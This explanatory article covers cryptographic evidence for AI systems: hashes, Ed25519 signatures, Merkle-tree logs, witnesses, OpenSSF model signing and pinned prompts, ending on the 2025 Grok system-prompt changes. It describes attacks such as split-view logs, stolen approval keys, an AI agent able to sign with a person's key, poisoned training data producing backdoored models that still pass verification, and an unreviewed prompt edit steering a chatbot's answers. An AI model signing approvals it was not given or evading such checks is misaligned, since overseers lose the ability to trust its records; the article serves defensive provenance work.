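# Signatures, pinned hashes and append-only logs as evidence of what an AI system produced and who approved it

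## Hashes, signatures and append-only logs

Cryptographic evidence about an AI system is data that lets an outside party check afterwards which files went into the system, what came out, and which keys signed the result. Developers and users attach it to model files, the instructions that steer a model, the answers and images a model produces, and people's approvals. Nearly all of it relies on three tools that predate today's AI systems. A hash is a short, fixed-length value computed from data, and it changes if any bit of the data changes. A digital signature is a value made with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature against the signed data. An append-only log is a list built so that outsiders can detect whether anyone has changed or removed a published entry.

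These tools work on bytes and keys. They do not directly show who held a key, whether a server ran the software it was supposed to run, or whether a text is correct. To learn these things, a reader also has to rely on some person, device or company.

### A record and seven questions

An invented case makes this concrete. A company has a language model draft its quarterly report. Ruth Hallam, the finance manager, reads the draft and approves it for release. The company keeps this record:

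| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Model manifest hash | Hash of the manifest, a list of the model's files with their hashes |
| Policy file hash | Hash of the file of standing instructions for the model |
| Input hash | Hash of the prompt and the sales figures |
| Output hash | Hash of the text of the report |
| Time | 14:05 UTC on 2 October 2026, when the draft was ready, by the server's clock |
| System signature | Signature over the five fields above, made with the server's key |
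| Approver signature | Signature over the same five fields and the system signature, made with Hallam's approval key |

An approval key is a private key that a person controls and uses to sign consent to one stated output or action, or to a stated range of them. The record holds no text. The company stores the report, the prompt and the model files itself, and a verifier needs copies of them to recompute the hashes.

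A shareholder, an auditor or a judge may ask seven questions of this record:

1. Is the report unchanged?
2. Which key signed it?
3. When?
4. Which model ran?
5. Did a person approve exactly this text?
6. Is any record missing?
7. Is the content right?

The hashes and signatures reliably show whether the text has changed and which key signed it. The company needs outside parties to make its claims about the time and about missing records credible. The model field shows only what the server reported, because software can write one model's hash into the record and run another. Hallam's signature ties her key to this exact output hash but doesn't show whether she read the twelve pages behind it. No field is evidence of whether the sales figures are right. Brömme (2026) similarly says in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* that a published hash supports a claim that a file existed in a given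 form by a given time, but does not by itself establish authorship, authorisation, truth or correctness.

### SHA-256 and canonical form

Most of the systems in later sections use the hash function SHA-256. It turns an input of any length into 256 bits, or 32 bytes, which software usually prints as 64 hexadecimal characters. The result for "abc" begins with ba7816bf. To check the report, a verifier runs SHA-256 on her own copy and compares the result with the output hash in the record.

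The comparison is reliable only if nobody can find a collision, that is, two different inputs with the same hash. If the company found one, it could show Hallam a harmless report, collect her signature, and later publish the other text under the same record. There are 2^256 possible hashes, but an attacker looking for any matching pair needs far fewer attempts, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of inputs tried. A match becomes likely after about 2^128 attempts, or 3.4 × 10^38, which would take a machine computing 10^18 hashes a second around ten trillion years. Matching a hash that is already fixed takes about 2^256 attempts. Brömme uses the longer SHA-512 for long-lived records, but describes this as a precaution and not a judgment against SHA-256, which NIST, the US standards institute, still approves.

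Hashing does not hide an input that has few possible values. If the input is either "approve" or "reject", anyone can hash both words and see which hash matches.

A more ordinary difficulty is that the same information can have several byte forms. Two programs may write one approval as follows:

```
{"status":"approved","pages":12}
{"pages": 12, "status": "approved"}
```

These lines mean the same thing to any reader, but their hashes are completely different. The signer and verifier therefore need a canonical form, an agreed byte-for-byte way of writing structured data. The JSON Canonicalization Scheme defines one for JSON, the text format in the example. For other material, the parties have to write their own rules, which Brömme says must cover ordering, character encoding, timestamps, metadata, redaction and attachments. For the report, the company must decide whether "the output" is the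 plain text from the model or the PDF that readers download, because exporting the same text to PDF twice can easily produce different bytes.

The rules must also give different records different bytes. If a program joins fields without a separator, the fields "12" and "3" become the string "123", and so do "1" and "23". The two records then share a hash although nobody has broken SHA-256. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026) represents each event by a fixed number of hashes and a signature over them, much like the record above. Its proof that one piece of evidence cannot fit two different events explicitly requires that any two events differ in the bytes of at least one field before hashing. Kao's company, Codebat Technologies, builds AI systems for regulated industries.

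### Ed25519 signatures

Computing a hash requires no secret, so anyone who alters the report can also compute a new hash for it. They can't produce a new valid signature without the signer's private key. Ed25519 is a widely used signature scheme, and *Edwards-Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (EdDSA)* (Josefsson and Liusvaara, 2017) describes it step by step for programmers.

The scheme computes with points on a particular elliptic curve. Two points on the curve add up to a third, and multiplying a point by a whole number n means adding it to itself n times. A computer finds n·B from n and B very quickly. For the way back, from the point n·B to the number n, nobody knows a practical method on ordinary computers. The formulas use these symbols:

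- B is a fixed point on the curve, the same for all users.
- L is a fixed prime number, slightly above 2^252, for which L·B is the curve's zero point.
- H is the hash function SHA-512, with its 64-byte result read as a number.
- M is the message, here the fields that the signature covers, in canonical form.
- The sign ‖ means that one string of bytes follows another.

To create a key pair, the signer draws 32 random bytes as the private key and hashes them with SHA-512. The software sets a few bits in the first half of the hash to fixed values, which gives a secret number s. The second half is a secret prefix for later use. The public key is the point A = s·B, which takes up 32 bytes.

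**Signing.** The signer's software computes four values in turn:

```
r = H(prefix ‖ M)
R = r·B
k = H(R ‖ A ‖ M)
S = (r + k·s) mod L
```

The signature is the pair (R, S), 32 bytes each and 64 bytes together.

**Checking.** The verifier has A, M, R and S. He computes the hash of R, A and M himself and tests whether

S·B = R + H(R‖A‖M)·A

A genuine signature passes because S·B = (r + k·s)·B = r·B + k·(s·B) = R + k·A. Reducing modulo L does not affect the result, since L·B is zero. If one character of M is different, the verifier computes a different k and the two sides are no longer equal.

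Including R in the hash stops a forger who lacks s. If the forger could choose R after learning k, they could pick any S and set R to S·B − k·A. But k depends on R, so each new R produces a new k. If two messages share the same r, subtracting one S value from the other leaves (k₁ − k₂)·s, and anyone can then solve for the private number s. Ed25519 derives r from the message and the secret prefix. This removes the need for a fresh random number at every signature, which was a common source of leaked keys in older schemes.

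Josefsson and Liusvaara point out that collisions in the hash function do not break this form of Ed25519. That protection does not extend to the running record, because Hallam signs a list of SHA-256 hashes. A collision in SHA-256 would still let someone replace the report without invalidating her signature.

The check uses only a public key, a message and two numbers, so a valid result identifies a key, not a person. To link the key to Ruth Hallam, a verifier needs a certificate or staff directory and has to trust whoever maintains it. The verifier also has to assume that only Hallam could use the key. An assistant with her laptop, malicious software, or an AI agent with access to the key file would each produce the same kind of signature. Kao's security proofs assume that only the rightful owner has the private key, and he leaves attackers who obtain signing keys midway to future work.

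### A hash chain of three entries

Each signature covers a single record, so the company could delete the record of an embarrassing first draft and every remaining signature would still pass the check. A hash chain links the records so that a missing one can be detected.

Let e1 be the record of a first draft that Hallam rejected, e2 the record of the report she approved, and e3 the record of a press release from the following day. Following Kao's construction, the chain starts from 32 zero bytes and works forward, with H now standing for SHA-256:

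```
c0 = 32 zero bytes
c1 = H(c0 ‖ e1)
c2 = H(c1 ‖ e2)
c3 = H(c2 ‖ e3)
```

If someone replaces the output hash in e2, the recomputed c2 changes. Because c3 is computed from c2, it changes too, even though e3 is untouched. A reader who wrote down the old c3 sees the mismatch. Deleting e1 or swapping two entries has the same effect. Kao proves the general statement by showing that two different sequences with the same final value would yield a collision in the hash function.

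To detect tampering, a reader needs a saved copy of c3 to compare with the log's current value. Somebody who controls the whole log can alter e2 and quickly recompute c2 and c3, and if he also holds the server's key, he can sign everything again. The new chain then passes verification on its own. A chain also verifies when its entries were false from the start, as an experiment on agent logs confirmed (see "Signed logs of agent actions and what they leave out").

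The other drawback is that to confirm an old entry belongs to the current chain, a verifier has to check every link after it. This is a lot of work in logs with millions of entries, which led to the tree design that most public logs use today.

### Merkle trees

The design goes back to *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, by Crosby and Wallach of Rice University (2009), which compared it with a hash chain on a log of 80 million events. A hash chain might need 800 MB of data to prove that one randomly chosen event is in the log, while their prototype needed 3 KB.

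They built on the Merkle tree, a tree of hashes that lets a short proof show that one entry belongs to a large log. Certificate Transparency then applied the idea to the web. Browsers accept a website's key because a certification authority, a company that vouches for the link between a domain name and a key, has signed a certificate for it. An authority can issue a wrong certificate by mistake or after a break-in. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, an experimental Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) specification by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes public logs in which domain owners can look for certificates they never requested. The logs make wrong certificates discoverable but do not prevent them. According to the specification, its tree is essentially that of Crosby and Wallach, apart from the handling of trees that are not full, and the same mechanism could log any kind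 of binary data.

A tree over eight entries looks like this:

```
                    root
              /              \
         h1234                h5678
        /     \              /     \
     h12       h34        h56       h78
     / \       / \        / \       / \
   h1   h2   h3   h4    h5   h6   h7   h8
```

The bottom row holds the hashes of the eight entries. Each hash above that row is computed from the two hashes below it, up to a single 32-byte root. *Verifiable data structures*, a transparency.dev guide from developers of log software, explains that changing one entry changes every hash on the path from that entry to the root. Laurie and colleagues put a zero byte in front of each entry before hashing and a one byte in front of each pair of hashes. Without these prefixes, an attacker could pass off a pair of hashes as an entry.

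Suppose that the record of the quarterly report is entry 6. The verifier has the record and a root that she trusts. The log operator sends her three hashes: h5, h78 and h1234. She then computes

```
h6    = H(0 ‖ entry 6)
h56   = H(1 ‖ h5 ‖ h6)
h5678 = H(1 ‖ h56 ‖ h78)
root  = H(1 ‖ h1234 ‖ h5678)
```

and compares the last value with the root. If they match, entry 6 is in the log. This inclusion proof is 3 × 32 = 96 bytes long, and the verifier learns nothing about the content of the other seven entries beyond a few hashes. Each doubling of the log adds one hash. At 1,048,576 entries, which is 2^20, the proof takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

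*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) reports a measured proof size of 448 bytes at 10,000 entries for PunkGo, a program that records what AI agents do on a user's own computer. That is 14 hashes, the expected number for a log of between 2^13 and 2^14 entries.

An inclusion proof covers the log at one moment. A reader who comes back after a month can ask for a consistency proof, which shows that the operator has only added to the log since her last visit. If she kept the root from when the log had four entries, h1234, the operator sends her h5678 and she computes H(1 ‖ h1234 ‖ h5678). If the result matches the current root, the first four entries are still in place. If she had last visited when the log had six entries, the operator would send h56, h78 and h1234. She would rebuild the old root from h1234 and h56, and the new one from all three. If the company had changed entry 2 in the meantime,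 h1234 would have a new value, and no list of hashes could produce both roots. By Laurie and colleagues' formula, the number of hashes in a consistency proof is at most the height of the tree plus one, which is 21 for the log of 1,048,576 entries.

### Checkpoints and witnesses

Both proofs start from a root hash that the reader already trusts, and so far the operator supplies it. A checkpoint is a signed statement of a log's length and root hash at one moment. Several log projects share a text format for checkpoints, which volunteers maintain under the name C2SP. The specification *tlog cosignature* has a sample checkpoint from a fictitious log, with one line each for the log's name, the number of entries (20,852,163) and the root hash, followed by the signatures. These few hundred bytes fix the content of all the entries, and an inclusion proof for any of them needs at most 25 hashes.

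A dishonest operator can still keep two logs. The company in the example could give its auditor a checkpoint for a tree that contains the rejected first draft, and give a regulator a checkpoint for a tree without it. All inclusion and consistency proofs pass as long as each reader sees only one of the trees. Log designers call this a split view. The specification *tlog checkpoint* forbids a log from signing two checkpoints that no consistency proof can connect, and anyone who holds such a pair can prove the violation to anyone else. But the auditor and the regulator hold only one each. Laurie and colleagues concede that such a log gets around their audits, and conclude that users must treat each log as a trusted third party. Kao calls the property he proves "non-equivocation", but his proof doesn't help here because it covers two histories with the same final hash, and the two trees in a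 split view have different ones.

Crosby and Wallach treated the operator as untrusted. In their model, anyone who adds an entry immediately passes the operator's signed commitment to auditors, who compare the commitments they receive and demand proofs that connect them. The scheme works if at least one auditor is incorruptible and each commitment is examined by at least one auditor. An operator who knows that nobody will examine a given commitment can cheat on it.

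Newer logs assign this work to witnesses. Mih (2026), in a draft specification for logs that one party runs on its own machines, defines a witness as a party other than the log operator that receives checkpoints, checks them against earlier ones from the same log, and retains or countersigns them. In *tlog witness*, the log sends the witness its new checkpoint and a consistency proof from the previous one. The witness checks the proof against its stored checkpoint and, if the two are consistent, returns a timestamped signature. It has to store only the latest checkpoint of each log. The operator can then bundle the record, the inclusion proof, the checkpoint and the witnesses' signatures into one file, which a verifier can check offline.

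A verifier who follows *tlog cosignature* requires a quorum, a minimum number of witness signatures. With five witnesses and a quorum of three, any two quorums share at least one witness, so a split view requires a witness who signs both versions. This protection fails if two readers rely on entirely separate sets of witnesses, because the operator can then show each set a different tree. Sigsum, a project for logging signatures, built a variant of witness signing into the log itself so that users do not have to arrange it themselves.

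A log without witnesses gives other people little protection against its owner, although it does protect the owner's data from them. Zhang states this limit for PunkGo, where the agents cannot alter the log but somebody with administrator rights can stop the program, edit the stored data and rebuild the tree. The limit matters for a report that a company issues to outsiders, because they need protection against dishonesty by the company itself.

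Witnesses also do not read the entries. They confirm that the log has only grown, which shows integrity (the recorded entries are unchanged) but not completeness (nothing that should have been recorded is missing). Completeness depends on giving people a reason to log everything. Laurie and colleagues hope that browsers will give certificate authorities that reason by refusing certificates that are not in a log. An auditor could likewise refuse any company report that comes without an inclusion proof, which would bring every published report into the log. The company would still have no such reason to log a rejected first draft, because nobody outside the company ever needs to accept it.

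### Stolen keys, expired keys and old signatures

Suppose that a thief copies Hallam's approval key in March 2027 and the company notices in May. The company revokes the key by publishing a notice that verifiers should no longer accept it. The notice does not change the Ed25519 signature check, so old signatures still pass. A forged approval that the thief dates to October 2026 also passes, because the time in the record is whatever its author wrote.

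A verifier now has to separate signatures made before the theft from those made after it, and she cannot do so from the signatures alone. She can reject everything signed with the key, including the genuine approval of the quarterly report, or accept everything, including the forgeries.

Trusted timestamps solve most of this. The company sends the hash of the finished record, including both signatures, to a timestamping service. The service adds the time and signs the two together in a token, using the internet standard format RFC 3161. A token dated 2 October 2026 shows that Hallam's signature predates the theft, and a thief in 2027 cannot obtain one with that date unless the service cheats or loses its own key. A witness's timestamp on a checkpoint does the same for every entry the checkpoint covers. A token shows only that the hash existed no later than the time stated, as Brömme puts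 it, and the hash may be much older. To set an earliest date as well, the author can include something in the record that nobody could have known in advance, such as a log's checkpoint from that morning.

The company must also choose the date from which the revocation applies. If it chooses May, forgeries from March and April still count as valid. Choosing March invalidates those forgeries, but it also invalidates Hallam's genuine approvals from those weeks, which she then has to review again.

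The same problem arises when a certificate expires. A certificate that links a key to a name usually has an end date, after which the issuer no longer vouches for the link. A signature made while the certificate was valid remains good evidence if a timestamp shows that it was made then. Some systems avoid long-lived keys by creating a new key for each signature (see "Signing model files: the OpenSSF standard").

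Signatures on records that must last for decades may become forgeable, because a sufficiently large quantum computer would break Ed25519, as Josefsson and Liusvaara state. Its owner could compute the private number s from the public key A, then sign anything in Hallam's name with any date, without touching her laptop. The best-known signature scheme that resists this attack is ML-DSA, which NIST standardised in 2024, but its keys and signatures are much longer. According to the IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a draft for a new kind of web certificate, ML-DSA-65, one of several versions, has public keys of 1,952 bytes and signatures of 3,309 bytes, against 32 and 64 bytes for Ed25519. The two signatures in the running record would grow from 128 bytes to 6,618 in total. This hardly matters for one quarterly report, but it does for websites, which send certificates with every new connection.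 The IETF draft therefore merges the log with the issuing of certificates and offers a signature-free option for clients that are up to date.

Log operators have begun to switch to ML-DSA. An earlier version of *tlog checkpoint* recommended Ed25519 for signing checkpoints, and the current one recommends ML-DSA-44, a smaller variant of ML-DSA. The TrustFabric team, which develops log software, reports on transparency.dev that its program Tessera accepts ML-DSA keys, that its test witnesses already return ML-DSA signatures, and that the team will eventually retire other signature types.

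The log is a good place to start adopting quantum-resistant signatures because its Merkle tree consists of hashes, and quantum computers threaten hashes far less than they threaten elliptic curves. If an Ed25519 signature from 2026 is in a tree whose checkpoint has a quantum-resistant signature from the same year, a verifier in 2050 can still establish that the Ed25519 signature existed before anyone could have forged it. One large quantum-resistant signature on a checkpoint can cover a million small Ed25519 signatures. Hayden-IO's *Dual-sign checkpoint with PQC signing algorithm* proposes that the log of Sigstore, a signing service for software, sign its checkpoints with both Ed25519 and ML-DSA-65. An attacker who recovered an old signing key would still have to enter each new forgery in the public log, where the key's owner could find it.

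## Signing model files: the OpenSSF standard

The first field in the quarterly report's record is the hash of a model manifest. The company downloaded the model's files rather than training the model itself, so the hash is useful as evidence only if the company can tie those files to the developer who released them.

A model often changes hands several times before anyone uses it. Google (2025) describes three usual stages: one team trains a large general model, a second trains it further for a particular task, and a third builds it into an application. The teams often work for different companies and pass the files through a model hub, a site that stores models for download, such as Hugging Face or Google's Kaggle. Anyone who can write to the storage along the way can alter the weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves, and nobody can spot the change by reading a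 weight file. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) points out that the hubs give no indication that an uploaded model matches what the developer meant to produce in training.

Four people from Google, the chip maker NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer lead the model-signing project of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). The project released version 1.0 of its signing tool on 4 April 2025 and published the file format as a separate specification, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), on 25 June. According to *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025), the format works for models of any type and size. It keeps the signature in a separate file, so publishers don't have to change or repackage the model.

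### One manifest for many files

A model is usually a folder containing one or more weight files, a configuration file that describes the model's structure, and a tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model processes. A publisher could sign each file separately, as some Linux distributions do with software packages, but users can then mix signed files that do not belong together, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025). The publisher could also pack everything into one large signed file, but then a user who needs only one part has to download and check the whole package.

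OMS uses a signed manifest. Suppose that the model behind the quarterly report has three files. Its manifest, with invented hashes cut to eight characters, looks like this:

```
config.json              5e1f0a7c
weights-1.safetensors    91c4d2e8
weights-2.safetensors    c07b36fa
```

The developer signs this list. The verifier's software checks the signature, then hashes every model file on her disk and compares the results with the listed values. The model passes only if all the values match.

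Now suppose someone replaces weights-2 with the file of the same name from last year's version of the model. The developer did release the old file, so if each file were signed separately, its signature would still be valid. With the manifest, verification fails because the software computes the hash 2ad98e15 where the manifest lists c07b36fa, even though the other two files match. If the attacker writes the old file's hash into the manifest, the developer's signature is no longer valid for it. He can still produce a mathematically valid signature by signing the altered manifest with his own key, and the verifier will detect this only if she has specified whose signature she expects. The instructions in IBM's *Signature verification*, for the company's Granite models, therefore have the user enter a particular IBM email address and IBM's login service.

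Verification also fails if a file is missing. When Red Hat signed a Granite model and then deleted its configuration file, verification failed even though the signature was unchanged. However, Red Hat's *Model Transparency* explains that the signing tool ignores the files of Git, the version-control system that many hubs use. Anyone can add files to the ignored folders without causing an error, so an application should not load anything from them.

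Files can also change after a successful check. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group that works with the OpenSSF project, recommends verifying a model right after download and again just before loading it into memory.

### Hashing and packaging a large model

Hashing a model takes far longer than signing the result. Sharma's *QKnot*, a student project at BITS Pilani's Dubai campus, reports that a signing tool that produces OMS-compatible files took 21 seconds to hash a 7 GB model and 19 milliseconds to sign it. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* shows a catalogue entry for Meta's Llama 3.1 that lists its size as 131 GB. Hashing it at the same speed would take about six and a half minutes.

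Each step of SHA-256 needs the result of the one before, so more processors do not speed up the hashing of a single file. They can hash several files at once, and the OpenSSF tool can also split very large files into parts and hash each part separately. With eight processors, hashing the 131 GB would take around 50 seconds if the disk can deliver the data that quickly. Splitting adds little to the manifest, since a 40 GB file in 1 GB parts needs 40 hashes, or 1,280 bytes. The signer and the verifier have to split the file at the same points, or their hashes will differ.

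Separate hashes also let a user verify only some of a model's files. Hubs often store one model in several formats, and a user who loads only one can skip checking the others.

The tool then puts the manifest into canonical form, which fixes the order of the files before anyone signs. Without this step, two computers might list the same folder in different orders. The tool can compute a root hash from the canonical list, which gives one short value for the entire model. Other documents can refer to the model by this value, and the company can use it in the model field of its record.

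According to Red Hat, the finished signature file has three layers. The innermost is the manifest, written as an in-toto statement, an existing format for claims about software files. An envelope called DSSE holds the statement and the signature together. Before signing, DSSE puts the length of each part in front of it, so that two different sets of parts cannot join into the same string. The outer layer, the Sigstore bundle, adds the public key, certificate or public log entry that the verifier needs to check the signature. Since the envelope contains the exact bytes that the developer signed, the verifier can check the signature without rebuilding the canonical form.

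### Sigstore: signing without a long-lived key

The tool's default method is Sigstore, the signing service whose log came up in the previous section. The signer does not need to store a private key, because the software creates a new one each time:

1. The signer logs in with an account at Google, GitHub or Microsoft. The login service issues a token, a short signed message that names the account. An automated training job can use an identity from the platform it runs on.
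2. The signer's software creates a key pair for this one signature. It sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
3. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that links the public key to the account. The certificate is valid just long enough to sign one model.
4. The software signs the manifest and throws the private key away.
5. The software enters the signature and the certificate in Rekor, Sigstore's append-only log. It saves the time of the entry and the inclusion proof in the signature file.

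The log entry timestamps the signature, so it stays valid after the certificate expires. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* gives a second reason for the log, which is to stop a rogue employee from releasing a model in the company's name. As with web certificates, the log only makes such a signature visible, so the company has to watch for entries under its own identity, and Red Hat advises signers to do this.

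A log alone does not rule out a split view, where users get different models under the same name. Even if the log's operator is honest, a publisher can sign and log two models under that name, and each user's inclusion proof will pass. Google therefore goes too far in claiming that the log makes split views impossible, so that any user would get exactly the same model.

Companies can also sign with their own key or certificate. NVIDIA signs each model in its catalogue with its private key, and users check the signature against NVIDIA's public certificate. The signature file has the same format in both cases.

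| | Sigstore | Company key or certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Signer has to protect | A login account or the identity of an automated job | A private key, for as long as it is in use |
| Verifier needs to know | The expected account and login service | The company's public key or certificate |
| Public list of signatures | Yes, in the log | Only if the company sets one up |
| Check relies on | The login service, Fulcio and the log | The source of the certificate |

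The last row matters in practice because NVIDIA's instructions have the user download the certificate from the same web service that provides the models. An attacker who controlled this service could replace a model, its signature and the certificate together, and a first-time user would see a successful verification. A user who had saved the certificate earlier would notice the change. The same risk applies to the verification tool, and NVIDIA recommends checking its hash before installing it.

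The Coalition for Secure AI objects to long-lived keys mainly because they leak, and a thief can then sign malicious files. Sigstore removes the stored key, but someone who takes over the login account or the automated job can still obtain valid signatures (see "Valid signatures on malicious packages: the TanStack compromise"). A company that already keeps its keys in special hardware, or signs on networks without internet access, has good reasons to keep using its own key. Sigstore is safer for a small team that would otherwise keep a key file on a laptop.

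### Three kinds of claim

A signed manifest makes one narrow claim about a model. The Coalition for Secure AI distinguishes three kinds of claim, and ends each with the phrase "as attested by identity A":

- An integrity claim states that model X has a particular hash.
- A provenance claim states that somebody produced model X by following process P with inputs I, for instance by training it on a named dataset.
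- A property claim states that model X has property P, such as a certain score on a test.

The phrase matters more as the claims become harder to check. For an integrity claim, the verifier can hash the files herself and needs A's signature only to learn who is making the claim. She usually cannot repeat the training, so she has to rely on A's word for a provenance claim. Test scores fall in between, since anyone with the model and the test questions can run the test again. A signature on a provenance claim records what A said and prevents A from denying it later. Users must still trust A that the claim is true, although Red Hat presents the signing project as a way to check claims about both integrity and provenance without having to trust the developer.

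Consistent with this, the Coalition advises users to first decide whether they trust A for this kind of claim, then check the signature, and trust A less if the claim turns out to be false. Several parties can sign claims about one model. A developer might sign the integrity claim and an outside laboratory might sign the test score. A careful buyer would probably prefer a score signed by the laboratory to one signed by the developer.

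OMS version 1.0 covers the first kind. Maruseac and colleagues describe a field for further information, but list it as a future feature.

Even an integrity claim does not establish who made the model. The Coalition says that signing helps producers assert ownership, because company A cannot pass off its model as company B's if B signs everything it releases. But A can download B's model, remove the signature file and sign the same weights under its own name, and both signatures will be valid. B can show that it signed first if its signature is in a public log.

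### Signing after training and at publication

A developer can sign a model as soon as training ends, when it publishes the model, or both. A signature from the training system shows which files came out of training, while one made at publication shows which files the company chose to release, but not whether anyone altered them earlier. Between training and publication, people copy the files, test them, and often convert them to another format, and an insider could swap a weight file at any of these steps.

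NVIDIA signs its models after training, optimisation and packaging, just before publishing them. Its signature protects users against a tampered download but gives no evidence about the earlier steps. If the model was also signed earlier, an auditor can compare the two manifests file by file and ask for an explanation of any differences. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing as early as possible and considers a second signature at publication worthwhile.

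Any later change to the weights requires a new signature. This includes fine-tuning, which is further training on data for a particular task, and quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16, so that the model fits on a smaller computer. A quantized model may give nearly the same answers as the original, but its weight files have different hashes, so the old signature fails. Because hashes do not measure similarity, a failed check does not show whether the change was a harmless conversion or a malicious edit.

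Whoever made the change has to sign the new files, which is appropriate because the original developer has never seen them. To link the new files to the original model, the new signer can add a provenance claim that lists the original's root hash as an input, a practice the Coalition calls signature chaining. The link is only the new signer's statement. A verifier who doubts it would have to repeat the conversion from the signed original, which works only if the conversion software produces identical bytes every time.

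### Adoption by publishers and hubs

NVIDIA was the first to start signing, in March 2025, shortly before the release of version 1.0. It has since signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue, NGC, which shows a "Signed" badge next to them. The company does not say the same of models from other publishers.

Google and OpenSSF tried a different arrangement on Kaggle. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes how the hub automatically signs each model during upload with the identity of the uploader's Kaggle account, then displays whether the signature is valid. The signature shows which account uploaded the files, which exposes a fake "Meta" account, but it does not cover anything that happened before the upload. The case study lists Kaggle as a hub with model signing but describes the work as an experiment, and HiddenLayer calls it a prototype.

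According to IBM's *Granite 4 bets big on small models*, the company signs all versions of Granite 4.0 on Hugging Face, a third-party hub. IBM released the models on 2 October 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *IBM Releases Open-Source Granite 4.0 Generative AI*). Users check the signature on their own computers with the OpenSSF tool. IBM calls the feature experimental, and its installation command requests version 1.1.1 of the tool, which has the status "Alpha" (Sigstore, 2025, *model-signing 1.1.1*).

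Hugging Face verifies signatures on Git commits, which are saved versions of a repository. Git lets authors enter any name they like. Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* explains that authors can sign their commits with GPG, an older signing program, and upload the public key to their account. The hub then marks a signed commit as "Verified" if the signature matches and "Unverified" if it does not, and leaves unsigned commits unmarked. A verified commit shows that someone holding a key registered to the account approved that version of the repository. Someone who receives only the model files has no commit to check, whereas an OMS signature file can be distributed with the model.

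Very few models on Hugging Face have a signature file. In July 2026, Sharma found one in 0.39 percent of the 10,000 most-downloaded repositories and in 0.10 percent of 10,000 others picked at random. For the 10,000 most popular packages on npm and PyPI, two large hubs for ordinary software, the figures were 25 and 23 percent. This is one student's audit without peer review, and it missed signed commits because it looked only for separate signature files, but these omissions are unlikely to explain such a wide gap. Most people who download a model today have no OMS signature to check, and for them a pinned hash is the simplest protection.

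### Pinning a model to a commit

Programs usually request a model by the name of its repository, such as "lab/report-model", and receive the latest version. The files stored under that name can change at any time.

Git computes each commit's hash from the files in that version, a description and the previous commit's hash, so a repository's history is a hash chain. For each large weight file, the commit contains a small pointer file with the real file's SHA-256 hash. IBM tells users to fetch the real files before verifying, since hashing the pointers would produce a mismatch. To pin a model, an application developer writes the full commit hash into the code next to the repository name. The program then loads that version or stops with an error.

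Suppose the lab closes its account, and a stranger registers the name and uploads a doctored model under it. Any program that loads "lab/report-model" by name alone now gets the stranger's files. A program pinned to the old commit hash does not, because the new repository has no commit with that hash. The stranger could restore the old commit, but only with the old files in it. Most Git repositories still use SHA-1, an older hash function for which researchers have found collisions, meaning different inputs with the same hash. Nobody has publicly managed the harder task of creating a new input that matches an existing hash.

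A pin works only if someone recomputes the hashes. Git does this when it clones a repository. A program that requests individual files from a hub by commit hash relies on the hub to send the right ones, unless it also hashes the files it receives.

A signature would also expose the stranger if the user checks that the signer is the lab. Signatures and pins differ when the lab itself publishes a corrected version. The signature on the faulty version remains valid, so a hub or an attacker could keep serving that version and it would pass verification. Pinning the corrected commit prevents this, but a pinned program receives no corrections until somebody updates the pin. A sensible routine is to check the signature when adopting a new version and then pin that version until the next review.

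### Backdoored models and unseen servers

A signature covers whatever files existed when the developer signed. If an attacker has planted doctored examples in the training data, the developer may unknowingly sign a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. The hashes will still match, so the model will pass verification. Google says that signing during training and checking before each use guarantees that users can trust a model, provided nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. But poisoned data can come from outside that infrastructure, even when it is secure. A model that performs poorly will also pass verification, and the Coalition for Secure AI says that signing does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness.

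Some model files can run code when an application opens them. The Coalition gives the example of a company that checks signatures and also forbids models in pickle, a Python format with this weakness.

The same paper claims that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability in case of failures", but nothing in the mechanism supports this. A signature can help a producer show that somebody else altered a model after release. If the fault was there before release, it helps the injured party prove where the files came from.

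This section covers only files that the verifier can hash. The shareholder who reads the quarterly report cannot access the company's server, and a signed, verified and pinned model is no evidence that the company used it for the draft (see "Proving which model produced an answer").

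## Fixing the version of a prompt or policy file: the Grok changes of 2025

The second field in the quarterly report's record is the hash of a policy file, which holds the company's standing instructions for the model, called a system prompt by chatbot developers. The software places this text before every conversation, so editing one sentence can change all answers within minutes without changing the model's weights. This happened publicly in 2025 to Grok, the chatbot run by Elon Musk's company xAI on its own site and on the social network X.

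### The changes of February and May 2025

In February, users found an instruction in Grok's search prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Fortune (2025) reported that Grok left such sources out of its answers for a time. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the change. In a post of 23 February, reproduced by Latin Times, he blamed an employee for making it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". xAI removed the instruction after users pointed it out. Users could find it because xAI did not stop Grok from disclosing its prompt, which Babuschkin described as a deliberate choice.

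On 14 May, Grok's reply bot on X began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about other things, such as business software. xAI responded with a statement that The Decoder (2025) dates to 16 May and VentureBeat prints in full. According to xAI, someone made an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m., which directed Grok "to provide a specific response on a political topic". xAI admitted that the person had circumvented its code review process for prompt changes. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, to add checks to stop employees changing the prompt without review, and to set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. It did not name the person, quote the added text or explain how the change got past the review.

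According to Babuschkin, one employee could change the prompt alone in February. A review process existed in May, but the server evidently loaded a prompt that had not passed review.

### Pinning a policy file

With a pinned policy file, the server itself checks for approval before it uses the text:

1. An engineer writes the new prompt, and software computes its hash.
2. Two reviewers other than the engineer read the text and sign an approval of that hash with their approval keys.
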